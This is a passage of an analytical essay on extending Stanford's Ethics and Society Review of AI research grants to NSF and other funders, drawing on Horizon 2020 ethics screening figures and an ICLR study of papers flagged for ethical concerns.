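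The founders also hoped that professional societies would adopt the model, including the Association for Computing Machinery, which in their words has a code of ethics but "few processes of ethics". A society that does not fund research would have to rely on its journals and conferences, which receive work only after it is done.

Bernstein and colleagues argue that a company would protect its reputation, preserve trust and prepare for regulation by tying such a review to hiring. These benefits give a company more reason to prevent harms that might embarrass it than to stop a profitable project that harms people it never hears from.

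The largest opportunity was at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports research across all fields of science and engineering. In Section 10343 of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, Congress had already given NSF until August 2024 to require applicants to address ethical and societal considerations where applicable. NSF also had to evaluate these considerations when it reviewed proposals. Applicants could describe foreseeable risks and ways to reduce them, or state that none were apparent.

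The provision had supporters outside Stanford. *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations" in the CHIPS and Science Act*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, presents it as a way to direct NSF's research toward society's problems. In *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society*, in the same publication, a member of Congress who backed the Act wrote that such provisions should help scientists consider the implications of their work throughout its life.

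NSF was still collecting ideas after the deadline had passed. Its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343*, published in late August 2024, asked how to build these considerations into NSF's merit review and promised only that the agency would use the answers at its discretion.

The ESR team replied that NSF should extend the Broader Impacts statement, in which applicants already describe how their work could benefit society, to cover harms as well. Reviewers would then ask three things:

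- whether the project could harm society
- whether the plan includes a way to evaluate harms
- whether the researchers are qualified to assess and reduce them

One or two extra panelists could help with this, or NSF could recruit outside reviewers for the projects that needed them.

This would require much less than the ESR does. Applicants would not have to answer a panel's comments, and no grant would wait for a better plan. Applicants would also have a reason to play down risks, as some of HAI's early applicants did, because a weakness found in NSF's merit review could cost them the grant. At Stanford, a team hears about a weakness after HAI has decided that it wants to fund the project, so the team can fix it. NSF could avoid this incentive by asking for a full statement only from applicants it intends to fund. The law seems to allow that, since it requires the considerations "prior to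 making the award".

The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB, 2024) recommended training instead, with modules on ethical and social considerations. NSF could require it for key personnel on research grants. Training would need no extra reviewers, but a general course cannot reveal that a particular team has left poorer patients out of its data.

NSF has since changed its rules several times without visibly taking the team's advice. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) made 16 revisions. None added a question about harm to society, though several carried out other sections of the CHIPS and Science Act, on Confucius Institutes, foreign funding and research security. Further changes in early 2026, which Akashian (2026) summarized for researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, concerned publications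 and data.

In July 2026, NSF proposed replacing the whole guide. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) lists new rules on research security and on ending grants among the main changes, but no question about societal harm. Parts of the draft anticipated government-wide grant rules that the White House budget office had proposed. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that in November NSF dropped its plan to follow those rules for now, so the draft's future is uncertain.

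The National Science Board, which sets NSF's merit review policy, has recommended renaming Broader Impacts "Societal Benefits". That name would make the criterion an odd place to discuss harms. In the board's 2025 survey of NSF staff, 96% of respondents thought it was clear how to assess a proposal's intellectual merit, but only 53% thought so for Broader Impacts. The ESR team's plan would add a harder question to a criterion that many staff already struggle to apply.

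### Who would do the reading

In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview, Magnus called scale the review's biggest challenge, contrasting 35 or 40 proposals with "400 or 4,000".

The pilot had about 15 panelists for 41 proposals. Two panelists read each proposal, so each panelist read five or six. At the same workload, 400 proposals would take nearly 150 panelists and 4,000 would take nearly 1,500. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that having staff or junior researchers sort the proposals first could halve the faculty's load, but a funder would still need over 700 panelists for 4,000 proposals.

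Sorting could also remove some of the review's value. In the pilot, panelists found new risks even in most of the seed projects they passed without requiring a reply. The founders planned for staff to comment on the proposals that didn't go to the faculty, so the staff would have to be good at finding such risks.

The European Union has run a grant-linked ethics review on this scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers Marie Skłodowska-Curie individual fellowships and training networks, as well as European Research Council (ERC) grants, all part of the EU's research program for 2014 to 2020. Together these programs selected about 2,300 proposals a year.

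Applicants filled in a checklist of ethics issues. After scientific reviewers had selected the best proposals, ERC staff checked which ERC proposals needed a full ethics screening, while most Marie Curie proposals received a full screening automatically. At least two outside experts did each screening, and serious or complex cases could get a longer assessment.

The experts cleared 42% of the selected proposals or found no ethics issues in them. They attached conditions to the other 58%, and the table gives the number of issues in that group.

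| | Individual fellowships | Training networks | ERC grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals selected for funding | 5,365 | 485 | 2,632 |
| Cleared with conditions | 3,054 | 417 | 1,465 |
| Issues named by applicants | 4,469 | 707 | 2,826 |
| Issues named by experts | 9,695 | 1,676 | 6,912 |
| Conditions due after signing the grant | 99.4% | 99.5% | 26.0% |

Experts named more than twice as many issues as applicants overall, and more than three times as many in the physical sciences and engineering. The gap across all applicants was probably smaller, because the comparison leaves out proposals that the experts had cleared. The comparison still supports the ESR's use of outside readers, since researchers in a very competitive program missed many issues in their own work.

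Horizon 2020 is evidence that a large funder can organize such a review, but weaker evidence that it can judge long-term harm to society. Its checklist included misuse and military applications, but most of the issues concerned research participants, personal data, animals, safety and work outside the EU. Experts can often settle those by asking for an approval or a data-protection plan, whereas it is harder to decide whether tutoring software will put teachers out of work.

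The Europeans also saved work by reviewing only proposals they wanted to fund, as Stanford does. Between 8% and 15% of applications to these programs succeeded, so an ethics review of every application would have covered roughly seven to twelve times as many proposals. NSF would face a similar problem if it added a reader to every merit panel. NSF already has trouble recruiting reviewers in fields where technology is developing rapidly, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, and an ESR would be most useful in those fields.

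### Whether the panel may refuse a project

In the pilot survey, no researcher moderately or strongly disagreed that the ESR should be able to reject an "especially ethically problematic proposal". That wording is easy to agree with, because few people would defend funding such a project and it does not specify what makes a proposal especially problematic.

Opinion was more divided in the interviews. Eleven of the 16 researchers at least somewhat supported giving the panel the power to reject projects. Five of those 11 strongly preferred that the panel first try to improve the project and reject only teams unwilling to engage. One earth scientist thought researchers were often unqualified to make the decision themselves and that an expert panel could protect both them and the public.

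Most of the doubts came from engineers. One feared that funding would come to depend on a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. HAI avoids this by judging merit first, but the ESR team's later advice to NSF would bring the two much closer together.

Another engineer argued that concerns about an outcome can make it more important to study. This is a good argument against rejecting projects that study a danger, such as how employers misuse sensors. It is weaker when the project would create the danger. Even then, a panel often has milder options than rejection, such as asking the team behind a toxicity model to restrict who can use it.

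A third engineer would stop research only if it were clearly harming people, and would otherwise trust it to lead to something good. Under that standard, an ESR could refuse almost nothing, since it deals mainly with harms that have not happened yet.

One medical researcher questioned how much authority the ESR should have, because an IRB that approves too many harmful experiments can expect serious trouble and the ESR faces no comparable consequences. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that when the panel misses something, it might publish a short statement acknowledging the problem and consider how to do better, which would be honest but not much of a penalty. A funder that gave its panel a real veto would also need a way for researchers to appeal and someone outside the panel to examine its record.

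A panel that never refuses anything risks "ethics-washing", in which a review makes research look responsible without changing it. The founders recognized this risk, and the pilot's approval of every proposal does not rule it out. But a low rejection rate alone does not prove that a review changes nothing. Horizon 2020 also very rarely rejected projects on ethical grounds, yet its experts imposed more than six requirements per proposal among those they cleared with conditions.

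For most projects, the power to withhold money until a team makes a specific commitment is more useful than a veto. Refusal still has to be possible, or a team could wait for the panel to give up. At Stanford, the panel advises and HAI decides, so a project can be refused without giving a few professors the final decision. Publishing summaries of the ESR's recommendations, an idea the interviewers raised with researchers, would let outsiders judge whether the panel was too harsh or too lenient.

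### Academic freedom and who decides

Bernstein and colleagues argue that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom because researchers can fund the same work elsewhere. That is a fair argument for a $75,000 seed grant from one institute. It weakens with every funder that adopts the review, and would do little to reassure a researcher who depended on a national agency that required it. The founders accept that they would have to reconsider if the practice became widespread.

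If a researcher can easily take a rejected project elsewhere, the review protects academic freedom but does not protect society from the project. As more funders require review, researchers have fewer other places to seek funding after a rejection. That stops more risky projects, but it also means a panel's mistakes can suppress more good research.

The founders propose publishing the principles that panelists use, although they admit they don't yet know how much mitigation is enough. Written limits would matter even more at a government agency, because different governments could interpret a broad question about harm to society very differently. In late 2024, the ESR team suggested that NSF list the exclusion of marginalized groups from science as an example of harm. About a year later, NSF deleted references to inclusivity from its own text on scientific integrity.

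Van Deelen reports that the budget office's proposed rules would let political appointees approve grants and let agencies end active ones when their priorities change. Under such rules, officials could use a vague harm criterion to block research they disliked. A funder could reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to name a specific harm, explain how the project might cause it and say what change would satisfy them.

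The ESR's founders recommend a panel drawn from a cross-section of respected and relevant faculty, so that even researchers frustrated by a decision can accept that reputable people made it. This may persuade other professors, but it gives people outside the university little reason to trust the result. The panel also leaves out affected communities, an exclusion that the ESR team itself counts among the common risks of AI projects.

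The founders do not explain why these communities were not represented on the panels, but the process makes including them difficult. Panelists comment within a week or two on projects about schools, hospitals, workplaces and sea levels, and no small group could speak for everyone affected. A funder could pay a few community members to serve on every panel and bring in others for the riskiest projects. For other projects, it could require researchers to consult the people affected before settling the design.

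### What a grant review would miss

A condition on grants does not apply to a company that develops AI with its own money. This gap matters more as private research grows. Stone (2026), NSF's acting head, noted in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that industry and philanthropy play a growing role in basic and applied research. University projects are still worth reviewing because companies can build on their methods and hire their students. But even a universal grant requirement would leave out much of the work that brings AI to the public.

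A panel will also miss harms that nobody foresees. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a healthcare algorithm that passes review and later turns out to be racially biased. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that advance approval has become a box to tick for some researchers, and that institutions should also review research afterward. A later review could not undo a harm, but it would let panels learn which of their predictions were wrong. Section 10343 includes a mild version of this by directing NSF to encourage grantees to update their account of risks in annual reports.

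Some of the best evidence on whether required ethics comments change AI research comes from conferences. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference whose reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of those 1,857 to a later public version and compared the two versions to see whether the authors had dealt with the concern.

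In 217 cases (49%), they saw no relevant change. In another 153 (34%), the authors mainly changed how they discussed the issue, for instance by adding a limitation. Only 76 papers (17%) had new methods or procedures that addressed it, such as safety tests, participant consent or the removal of identifying details.

The study didn't compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, so some of those 76 teams might have made the same changes anyway. It could also understate the effect of flags, because it leaves out abandoned projects and papers the conference accepted, where reviewers might have had more influence. Still, the study examined changes in the papers themselves, whereas the ESR's evaluation relied on researchers' self-reports.

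The results support the ESR's decision to review projects early, and Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics review before the full paper. But they did not test whether earlier comments would have worked better.

They also read the complete review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection. Early review does not solve this problem, because researchers could also drop their commitments once a funder releases the money. Horizon 2020 offers one remedy, which is to make an ethics requirement something researchers must deliver by a set date during the grant. A funder that copied the ESR could do the same and hold back part of the money until the team delivered.
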